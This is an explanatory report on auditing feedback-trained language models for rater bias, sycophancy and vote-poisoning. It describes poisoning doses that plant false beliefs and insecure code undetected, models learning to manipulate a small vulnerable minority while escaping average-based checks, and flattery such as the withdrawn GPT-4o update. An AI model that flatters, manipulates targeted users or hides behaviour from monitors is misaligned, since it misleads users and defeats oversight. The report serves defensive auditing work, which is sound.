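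With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate on false news. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all favor the same change, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and does not counteract it. A large user base therefore protects against such attacks less than it seems to.

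The attack was much weaker when the model gave open-ended answers. False facts rarely appeared at ordinary doses, and even 5,000 malicious examples among 10,000 produced them in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard dose. The model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it more likely. DPO was also less vulnerable than KTO, with attack success rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The experiments did not include the limits on repeated votes or the checks for suspicious accounts that a company might use.

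### Do simulated users exaggerate the danger?

The main objection to this research is that its simulated users are too easy to exploit. In the therapy setting, a language model played someone looking for an excuse. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and in the advice setting, harmful choices turned out well. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of these setups are unrealistic. They reply that they aimed to show what can happen rather than how often, and that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for it to happen. They also point out that companies already train on simulated human feedback, so the simulation's weaknesses become weaknesses in the real reward.

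The reply is convincing about the incentive but less so about the size of the effect. A 2% minority is enough only if the model can recognise it reliably, and the experiments gave the model unusually clear cues. The ratings are also uncertain, because Eshuijs and colleagues found that their simulated users' ratings agreed poorly with those of a second language model.

There is better evidence that real people reward advice that harms them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The advisers were following instructions and had not learned from ratings, so the experiment shows that people can reward manipulation but not that training on their ratings would produce it.

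Models in live products have learned easier ways to please users. Meta's assistant, trained on users' heart reactions, learned to say goodbye too often, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. Neither model was shown to lie for approval or single out vulnerable users, but averages would probably not reveal such targeting. If a model encouraged harmful behaviour in 90% of its conversations with 2% of users and never with anyone else, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain about nine examples.

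## Auditing the feedback and the reward model

A developer can look for rater bias before training a policy, first in the labels and then in the reward model fitted to them. These checks can reveal a preference before policy training can amplify it, but they cannot show exactly how the finished model will behave.

### Who reacted, and to what

User feedback comes from the few people who react, so an audit begins by comparing them with those who don't. Logs usually contain the topic, language and length of both groups' conversations. A difference between the groups is a warning sign, but it does not show whether satisfied users react more often to some kinds of response than to others, which is what distorts the reward.

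To measure how much unprompted feedback depends on who chooses to give it and when, the developer can ask for a rating after a random sample of responses. If the users asked rate flattering and plain responses equally well, but flattering ones get more unprompted thumbs-up, the difference comes from who reacts and when, not from a general preference for flattery. The sample is useful only if most people answer the request.

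Some influences on a user's choice can't be seen in the text of the responses. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that visitors may trust a response more because it appeared quickly, or vote without reading both responses. The developer therefore needs to log how long each response took to appear and how long the user looked at the responses before voting.

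### Agreement between raters

Raters sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where their original preference was slight. If a rater picks their usual favourite with the same probability each time, 68% self-agreement implies that this probability is 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Low agreement between two people may therefore reflect each person's inconsistency more than a difference in taste.

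Using more raters per item makes ratings more reliable but increases the cost. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a comparison of text and audio ratings, found that moderate reliability required three or four raters per item. Good reliability would cost about nine times as much as using a single rater. Raters also tended to favour the response presented most recently, so the order of responses should be randomised.

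Adding raters does not remove a bias they share, and that bias can make the labels look more reliable because raters agree more often. Suppose two responses are equally good and each rater independently picks the one the bias favors with probability $p$. Two raters then make the same choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 50% without a bias ($p = 0.5$) and 82% when $p = 0.9$.

Leaving out one rater at a time does not expose a shared bias either. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs written to different levels of quality and chose the better one 66.9% of the time. Dropping any single annotator left the figure between 66.1% and 67.5%. The result therefore did not depend on any one annotator, but a taste common to all of them would still affect the figure whichever one was dropped.

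### Regressing choices on features

Sharma and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to crowdworkers' choices. An audit can use a version with separate terms for quality and for the order of the responses:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = a + \gamma\,(q_A - q_B) + \sum_i \theta_i\,(f_{i,A} - f_{i,B})$$

Here $q$ is a separate quality score, $f_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in a response, and $a$ is any advantage of being shown first. Each coefficient $\theta_i$ is the change in log-odds per unit of feature $i$. It is on the same scale as a Bradley-Terry reward, so we can use it to predict amplification.

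A program can count many of the features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measures how many of a response's words also occur in the request. A human or AI grader has to judge whether a response agrees with the user. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) can help find biases that nobody has thought to list. It derives short, readable principles from the recorded choices and uses AI annotators to test them.

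*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a real coefficient. It examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one of two responses was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. In a regression with no other variables, the coefficient is $\ln(65.5/34.5) \approx 0.64$. At $\beta = 5$, a reward gap of that size would multiply the odds of a list by about 25.

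Some of those lists were probably better answers. If adding a quality score lowered the coefficient to 0.25, a list would win 56% of comparisons between equally good responses. Tuning on this remaining preference would multiply the model's odds of writing a list by about 3.5.

Even with a quality score in the data, it is hard to control for quality when quality and length rise together. Few comparisons can then separate the two, so the coefficients for both become uncertain. In *JudgmentBench*, the better outputs were usually longer, and length accounted statistically for about 66% of the annotators' advantage over guessing. The paper warns against reading this as a length bias.

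If the graders who supply the quality scores share the raters' taste for lists, they will score lists as better, and the bias will appear in the regression as an effect of quality. The scores should rest on evidence that the raters lacked, such as a reference answer, a program's test results or an expert's unhurried check.

A small coefficient does not show that the data is free of bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only limited influence in HH-RLHF, yet the same dataset contains the 58% preference for inappropriate agreement described earlier.

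The regression can also include a separate coefficient for each rater, which helps to find unusual ones. *BA-DPO* proves that the votes determine the differences between raters if shared comparisons link all the raters. Paid annotation can easily meet this condition. In MultiPref, for example, four of 227 annotators judged each comparison. Users judge only their own conversations, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether a poor rating comes from a harsh user or a bad response. Having annotators judge a sample of the users' comparisons would provide the shared comparisons. It would also show how far users and annotators differ on the same responses.

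### The conditions of rating

The same rater may also judge differently under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater state shift" for a sustained change in a rater's mood, attention or emotional control during annotation. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain reward responses that immediately validate feelings but postpone practical advice.

In one illustration, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, who choose such responses 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. This moves an even preference to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a thousand annotators provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

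A direct audit would look for preferences that drift during a session, or that change across many annotators at once after a new rule or a run of distressing material. This would require timestamps, rater identities and a record of what each annotator had recently read. Outsiders rarely have these, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an indirect test on finished models, using 200 prompts divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. The test measures how soon a response validates the user's feelings, how much it validates compared with how much it advises, and how often the model refuses. If annotators' strain had shaped the labels, validation should be high on the distressing prompts and ordinary on the neutral ones.

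The paper sets thresholds for success but reports no data. Its planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3. GPT-4o judged that model's newly generated preference pairs, so the pilot could show whether the measurements work, but not whether strained annotators had any effect. *Same Words, Different Judgments* provides the nearest evidence. It found that longer rating sessions did not lower the quality of the data, which is mildly reassuring but reveals little about the effects of distress.

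### Pairs that differ in one feature

The next check gives the reward model matched pairs, like those that isolated the preference for bold type. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in this way, with 100 requests for each. They built the pairs in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answers the request.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer.
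3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out again.

The reward model then compares only the two rewrites. Rewriting also changes other things, such as how smoothly a text reads, so comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the feature.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team calculated two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data gave these average results:

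| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Sycophancy | a little below people's | about 50% |

The reward models favored length, jargon and vagueness more than people did, but favored lists just as much. They also preferred sycophantic responses at close to the same overall rate as people, yet disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, so similar overall rates do not show that a model and people prefer a feature in the same cases.

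Some of that disagreement is noise in the human judgments. The paper scores agreement as 100% for a unanimous vote and 67% for a two-to-one vote. Three people choosing between the responses at random would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. Actual agreement was 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, so the majority vote may mean little on many of these pairs. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

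The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in slightly under half the pairs, so tuning on them would not necessarily increase jargon, but it would leave more than people want. To predict whether jargon would increase, an auditor also needs the size of the reward gap, which Shapira and colleagues measured for agreement.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, on questions with known answers, which avoids relying on a human majority. To test for length bias, they compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones that averaged either 171 or 477 words. The oldest reward model favoured the long answers, but several newer ones penalised them so much that they more often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An audit that tests only for a preference for length would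 miss this penalty.

Hedging gave a more consistent result. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one that expressed no doubt. This is direct evidence that reward models prefer confidence, which earlier studies of tone had left unclear, but it doesn't show whether the people who labelled their data do too.

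To test for bias toward agreement, Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models switched to the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. An inability to identify the right answer cannot explain the change, because the models had identified it without the suggestion.

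### What the benchmarks leave out

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

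The last area, Ties, comes closest to an audit of bias. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them all above any wrong one. The difference in score between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the differences among the right ones. A reward model with a strong arbitrary preference for "red" would lose points.

None of the six areas separately tests the effect of length, formatting or agreement with a user's mistake. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first with 84.1%, but in Fein and colleagues' test it switched to the user's wrong answer 31% of the time.

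*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of style by including three versions of each right and each wrong answer: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing right answers with wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, and in the three hard ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A leading reward model of the time got 46.6% of these right, which is worse than guessing. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version with one crucial word wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error. The benchmark covers only two features of style, length and formatting.

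A high benchmark score may not predict a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after tuning. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench's successor correlate better with results, especially for best-of-N selection. But they found that tuning can still go badly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, whatever the benchmark score.

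Any fixed set of responses has a deeper problem, because optimisation leads the policy to write responses outside the set. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score on a fixed set can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. None of the 30 published corrections it surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened. The paper recommends optimising against the corrected reward, starting from at least two base policies, by best-of-N selection or by training, and tracking several features at once.

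### AI judges in place of users

Because users' reactions are slow to collect, developers may use a language model to predict them. When three commercial models judged the sycophancy pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An audit that relied on these judges would overstate how much users want to be flattered, and training on the judges' choices would build that exaggerated preference into the trained model.

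Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared AI preferences with votes on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the ranks into four levels of engagement. They then tested how well four language models could reproduce this order. Claude did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.18, while the other three had correlations at or slightly below zero.

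The team also had language models write an answer for each level of engagement. A predictor trained on these answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (correlation 0.95), but its correlation for real answers was −0.07. The language models had added more explicit reasoning at each higher level, whereas real votes were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable wording.

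Votes are an imperfect standard, however. Early answers have more time to collect them, and well-known writers already have an audience. When 100 people compared AI answers with real ones directly, they preferred the AI answer 60.4% of the time, even though they nearly always thought the real one looked more human. What people click on while browsing may differ from what they choose when asked, and neither shows which answer is true.

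AI judges are therefore safer for detecting a feature, such as whether a response endorses a false claim, than for predicting whether users will like the response. Before substituting a judge for users, a developer can run the regression above on the judge's choices and on users' choices for the same pairs. If the coefficients differ for the feature under audit, the judge can't replace the users.

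### A worked audit

Suppose a company plans to tune its assistant on users' side-by-side choices at $\beta = 5$ and wants to know whether this will make the assistant endorse false claims more often. The base policy endorses 10% of the false claims that users state, and the company decides in advance to accept at most 12%. These figures are invented.

**Labels.** The team draws 1,000 comparisons in which the user made a checkable false claim and only one response endorsed it. Annotators with reference material confirm the error and score both responses for clarity and completeness. They leave correctness out of the quality score because the two responses always differ on it. The regression gives endorsement a coefficient of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.33), which means users would choose the false endorsement 55% of the time if the responses were otherwise equal. The coefficient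 should be well below zero because a correction is better than an endorsement, whereas the ideal coefficient for length is zero.

Going from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by 1.23, which takes a reward gap of only 0.04 at $\beta = 5$. Labels alone can hardly confirm that the gap is this small, because even if users had no preference, the team would need nearly 10,000 such comparisons to bring the upper end of the interval below 0.04.

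**Reward model.** The reward model can score as many responses as the team can generate, so a precise estimate is easier to get here. (A team using DPO can fit a reward model to the same labels for the audit.) The team samples endorsements and corrections from the base policy for several hundred prompts and finds that endorsements score 0.30 higher on average. The formula for the best policy then predicts that false endorsements will rise from 10% to about 33%.

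In the best-of-N test, the team draws 16 responses per prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Of these winners, 28% endorse the false claim. With a second base policy, the share rises from 6% to 19%. The team also records length, hedging and refusals so it has a baseline if it later corrects the reward.

Training should stop if the upper end of the interval for the reward gap is above 0.04, or if best-of-N selection pushes either policy past 12%. Failing the best-of-N test is enough even when the average gap passes, because the average can hide a few endorsements with very high scores. Here the reward fails both tests, so the company should not train on it.

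## Testing the model before and after release

An audit of the reward ends before training begins, so the finished model needs its own tests. In April 2025, OpenAI ran such tests on a GPT-4o update and still released it, then withdrew it days later.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI first explained the failure in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the withdrawal. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gave details of the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

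To update a ChatGPT model, OpenAI tries many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones. In April it combined changes that aimed to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward for responses that users would mark thumbs-up rather than thumbs-down.

The new model then went through four kinds of test:

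- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of mathematics, coding and personality. The results were generally good.
- Safety evaluations had the power to block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do.
- In-house experts on model behaviour chatted with it. Some felt that it was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
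- A small A/B test compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Despite its experts' unease, the company decided to launch because the test scores were good.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

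OpenAI then promised to treat personality problems, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and publish fuller release notes. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback.

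### How far user feedback was to blame

In its first statement, OpenAI mainly blamed feedback, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, it gave a more cautious early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI said the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

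User feedback is therefore a probable contributor, by OpenAI's account, among several changes that acted together. Neither statement includes an experiment that separates them.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose the primary reward scores agreement with a false claim 0.5 lower than a correction, and the untuned model agrees 30% of the time. At $\beta = 5$, tuning on this reward alone reduces agreement to 3.4%. The developer then gives 30% of the weight to a second reward. If that reward scores agreement and correction equally, the tuned model agrees 6.9% of the time, because the primary reward counts for less. If the second reward comes from users and scores agreement 0.4 higher than correction, the model agrees 12% of the time. That is more than three times as often as the model tuned on the primary reward alone, although the combined reward still scores corrections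 higher. About 40% of the increase comes from diluting the primary reward, and any other new signal with the same weight could have caused that part.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs data in this way before. But in its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Only this particular reward may have been new, in which case OpenAI had already used thumbs ratings in some way for a while without a comparable failure.

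### What an A/B test can and cannot detect

The A/B test was supposed to catch problems that the offline evaluations missed. It failed because OpenAI judged the results by the same kind of approval that had helped train the model.

Let $\Delta A$ be the difference in approval between a new version and an old one, and $\Delta f$ the difference in how often they show some feature, such as agreeing with a mistaken user. If the feature earns extra approval $b$ whatever the quality of the response, then

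$$\Delta A = \Delta Q + b\,\Delta f$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the difference due to real quality. The test measures only $\Delta A$. Suppose that 65% of mistaken users approve of a response that agrees with them and 50% approve of a correction, and that the new version agrees 76% of the time instead of 30%. Approval among these users rises by 0.15 × 0.46, or 6.9 percentage points. The new version could be worse in other ways, enough to cost it five points of approval, and still win. A larger trial measures $\Delta A$ more precisely, but it does nothing to separate the two terms.

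Choosing which version to release by user approval also adds optimisation pressure. A company that tests eight candidates and ships the one with the highest approval is doing best-of-8 selection on whole models, so its releases will drift towards what users approve of even if no candidate was trained on user feedback.

Random assignment is still valuable because it gives both versions the same mix of real users, but the conversations need to be scored differently. Annotators with reference material could estimate $\Delta f$ by sampling conversations from each version and counting how often each version endorses something false. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked signals that would have shown sycophancy in enough detail.

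### Advice that people like and advice that helps

An A/B test scored by approval would still be a fair guide if people approved of the advice that served them best. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do when the advice is about a quarrel.

They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The second also varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to justify or to condemn their actions. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply on scales from 1 to 7.

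| Participants' rating | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical one. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI system had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

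In the last row, participants preferred the sycophantic adviser on both measures, so a company is unlikely to solve the problem by replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with return visits.

The experiments probably overstate how much people like flattery, because they had no balanced adviser. In the live chats, the alternative adviser was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of being condemned. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we don't know who later made amends. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so a participant who had behaved well might have been right to feel more confident.

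### Ratings of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looked for a similar divergence among people using Claude. Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs, or that the user hands over a moral judgment or personal decision that ought to be their own. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In most of these cases, Claude validated what the user already believed, and it rarely invented claims outright.

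The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The results were more mixed for harm that had apparently already happened. The share of thumbs-up was again above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. Users in the latter group had often sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed by the time they rate, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy usually has not noticed anything wrong.

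This evidence comes from real use, but it is correlational. The people who have such conversations may be more generous raters, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The classification is also rough. More than 95% of the model's severity labels were within one level of a human's label, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate", across the study's cutoff.

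The study then examined one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, picking the response the model scored highest out of up to 32 did not much change how common such replies were. Users had seemed to favour these replies in their thumbs ratings. The preference model did not, but it would not have counteracted the users' preference either.

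### Reversing the user's stance

A test for sycophancy needs a measure that does not depend on whether users are pleased. One of the simplest tests is to ask the model the same question in two separate conversations, with the user taking the opposite side in the second.

A journalist tested ChatGPT with opposing claims about social media in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. When told that social media had made people happier and more connected, ChatGPT agreed only in part. When told in a fresh conversation that it had made people lonelier, ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes". Both answers included qualifications, but the opening shifted towards the user's view each time.

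With many conversations on each side, we can turn the shift into a score:

$$D = P(\text{model supports the claim} \mid \text{user supports it}) - P(\text{model supports the claim} \mid \text{user rejects it})$$

If the user's opinion makes no difference, $D$ is zero. Calculating $D$ doesn't require a correct answer, so it works for politics and taste as well as for facts. A single pair is weak evidence because a model's answers vary between attempts. If a model supports the claim in 60 of 100 conversations with supporters and 40 of 100 with opponents, $D$ is 20 percentage points, give or take about 14.

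The tester can also describe a quarrel twice, once from each person's side. If the model answers both times that the person did nothing wrong, it is probably telling people what they want to hear.

A model can get a good score without being honest, because $D is zero if it never takes a position or gives everybody the same wrong answer. The tester should therefore also record how often the model takes a position and, where the facts are checkable, how often it is right. The user's message must contain only an opinion, because a good reason or relevant experience ought to change the answer. When the TechRadar journalist said they had 15 years' experience in technology reporting, ChatGPT gave more credit to their eye for AI writing but still disputed the claim, which seems a reasonable amount of deference.

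### Benchmarks and their blind spots

Early benchmarks turned such prompts into fixed test sets. SycophancyEval, which Sharma and colleagues released with their 2023 study, tests, among other things, whether a model abandons a right answer when challenged. Tests of this type are useful for measuring factual agreement, but they missed nearly all the harm in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

Tests of literal agreement also miss a common form of flattery. Suppose a user writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the model replies that they did what was right for them. The reply would pass such a test because it contradicts the user's statement, but it is what the user hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, which they define as affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. The same group designed another benchmark, ELEPHANT, to measure it.

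In their study of 11 models, Cheng and colleagues used a simpler measure, the action endorsement rate. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. (The chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline, which suggests that the 48% is in percentage points and that the models' average rate was near 87%.) The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster 51% of the time.

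In the 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues explain how they scored the advice. GPT-4o sorted each response into one of four classes: it explicitly endorsed the action, explicitly declined to endorse it, endorsed it only by implication, or was neutral. Human annotators confirmed that the first two classes were reliable but the other two were not, so the main rate uses only the explicit ones:

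$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{explicit endorsements}}{\text{explicit endorsements} + \text{explicit non-endorsements}}$$

This leaves out most of the responses. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests counted. The finding held when the team included the other classes in various ways, but a developer who tunes a model to lower this rate could wrongly conclude that the model has improved. Suppose a model gives 600 explicit endorsements and 300 explicit non-endorsements, a rate of 67%. If training changes 400 of the endorsements into replies that help the user go ahead without explicitly endorsing the plan, the rate falls to 40%, even though the model opposes the plan no more often than before.

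The Reddit test has a different weakness. It includes only posts whose authors the forum blamed, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score. Adding posts where the forum sided with the author would expose such a model. It would also show whether a model that clears 51% of the blamed authors is biased in favour of users or just bad at judging disputes.

### Adjusting for length and style

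A sycophancy score is no help if the new model wins on other tests merely by writing more. HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, awards points for meeting a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the score therefore includes a correction for the average length $L$ in characters:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 2.99 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

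The correction changes the ranking of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

A fixed penalty per character applies equally to padding and useful detail, and it favors short answers. The adjustment adds about six points to a 1,000-character answer, so a model trained on the adjusted score might learn to leave out a warning that a patient needs.

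The regression used to audit preference labels can also estimate how style affects people's votes between two models. Its constant term measures the new model's advantage when both responses have the same style. Suppose a new model wins 58% of votes, a log-odds of 0.32. Only the new model uses a list in 60% of comparisons, only the old one does in 5%, and using a list adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Lists then account for roughly (0.60 − 0.05) × 0.4 = 0.22 of the advantage. The remaining 0.10 corresponds to a win rate of about 52.5%, a much weaker case for releasing the model.

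Style control removes both the deserved and the undeserved credit that an answer gets for using a list. It also doesn't correct for sycophancy, since a short, plainly formatted answer can still flatter the user. Correcting for sycophancy requires adding agreement with the user as a feature, which an ordinary word counter cannot measure.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some harmful responses, such as a false booking confirmation, please users only until they discover the problem. A developer can test for this by randomly assigning users to two versions of the model, recording their immediate ratings, and asking them a week later how the advice turned out. If a new version gains seven points of approval at first but loses three by the following week, the initial gain was misleading.

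The follow-up detects only harm that users have discovered. In *Who's in Charge?*, most of the users who had apparently acted on false beliefs went on believing them, so they would presumably have given the same good rating a week later. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, because satisfaction also depends on the user's opinion. It is safer to use records that do not depend on that opinion, such as whether the booking exists, whether the code still runs, or whether a student can solve a similar problem without help.

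People who felt let down may have left the product and may never answer the question. A developer should compare reply rates across versions and treat a lower rate for one version as a possible sign that it let users down.

A product that retrains as often as Cursor's would release many new versions before users' answers about delayed outcomes arrived. One solution is to keep a small group of users on a single version for a month. This measures slow effects, but only for a version that most users no longer use.

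### Testers with the power to stop a launch

In OpenAI's process, only the experts who tested GPT-4o noticed anything wrong. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' judgment.

Expert testers sometimes feel uneasy about a good update simply because it is different. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers object to 80% of harmful updates and 20% of good ones. Only about 31% of the updates they object to would be harmful. That is too low to justify abandoning every update they dislike, but an objection still roughly triples the probability that an update is harmful. The sensible response is to delay the launch and design a test for whatever felt wrong to the testers. For GPT-4o, such a test might have taken a few days, and reversing the user's stance would have been an obvious first check.

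Testers must hold about 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100. They must also recognise the fault, which is hard with flattery because a single warm reply looks harmless. Comparing the old and new versions side by side, without knowing which is which, makes a shift easier to see. It also helps if testers write down their opinion before looking at the A/B results, because a good score can lead them to dismiss a vague doubt.

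Even a careful panel of professional testers differs from the public. Its members are seldom in distress, and they seldom have months of stored conversations or badly want the model to approve of a plan.

### Faults that an average hides

Williams and colleagues' simulated model learned to exploit a 2% minority of users and behave well with everyone else. If everyone uses a product equally, and the model encourages a harmful plan in 80% of its conversations with such a group and in none of its other conversations, the behaviour appears in 1.6% of all conversations. A company that tolerates a rate of up to 2% would release the model.

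An imperfect classifier makes the fault even harder to see. If it catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, then among 10,000 random conversations it would flag 144 of the 160 harmful ones and about 197 harmless ones. Most of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. In a sample of 200 conversations only from the affected group, the same classifier would flag about 145, nearly all of them correctly.

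Testing by group is therefore far more efficient if the groups are well chosen. A model can treat users differently only based on information in its input, so testers should define groups by what that input contains, such as the topic, signs of distress, a stated job, the language, or the contents of memory. Grouping users by something the model cannot infer, such as how they pay, is unlikely to separate the people it treats badly from the rest.

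Checking many groups also creates false alarms. If a fault occurs in 2% of conversations everywhere and a tester takes 50 conversations from each of 100 groups, about two groups will show a rate of 8% or more by chance. A fresh sample from those groups can show whether the higher rate is real.

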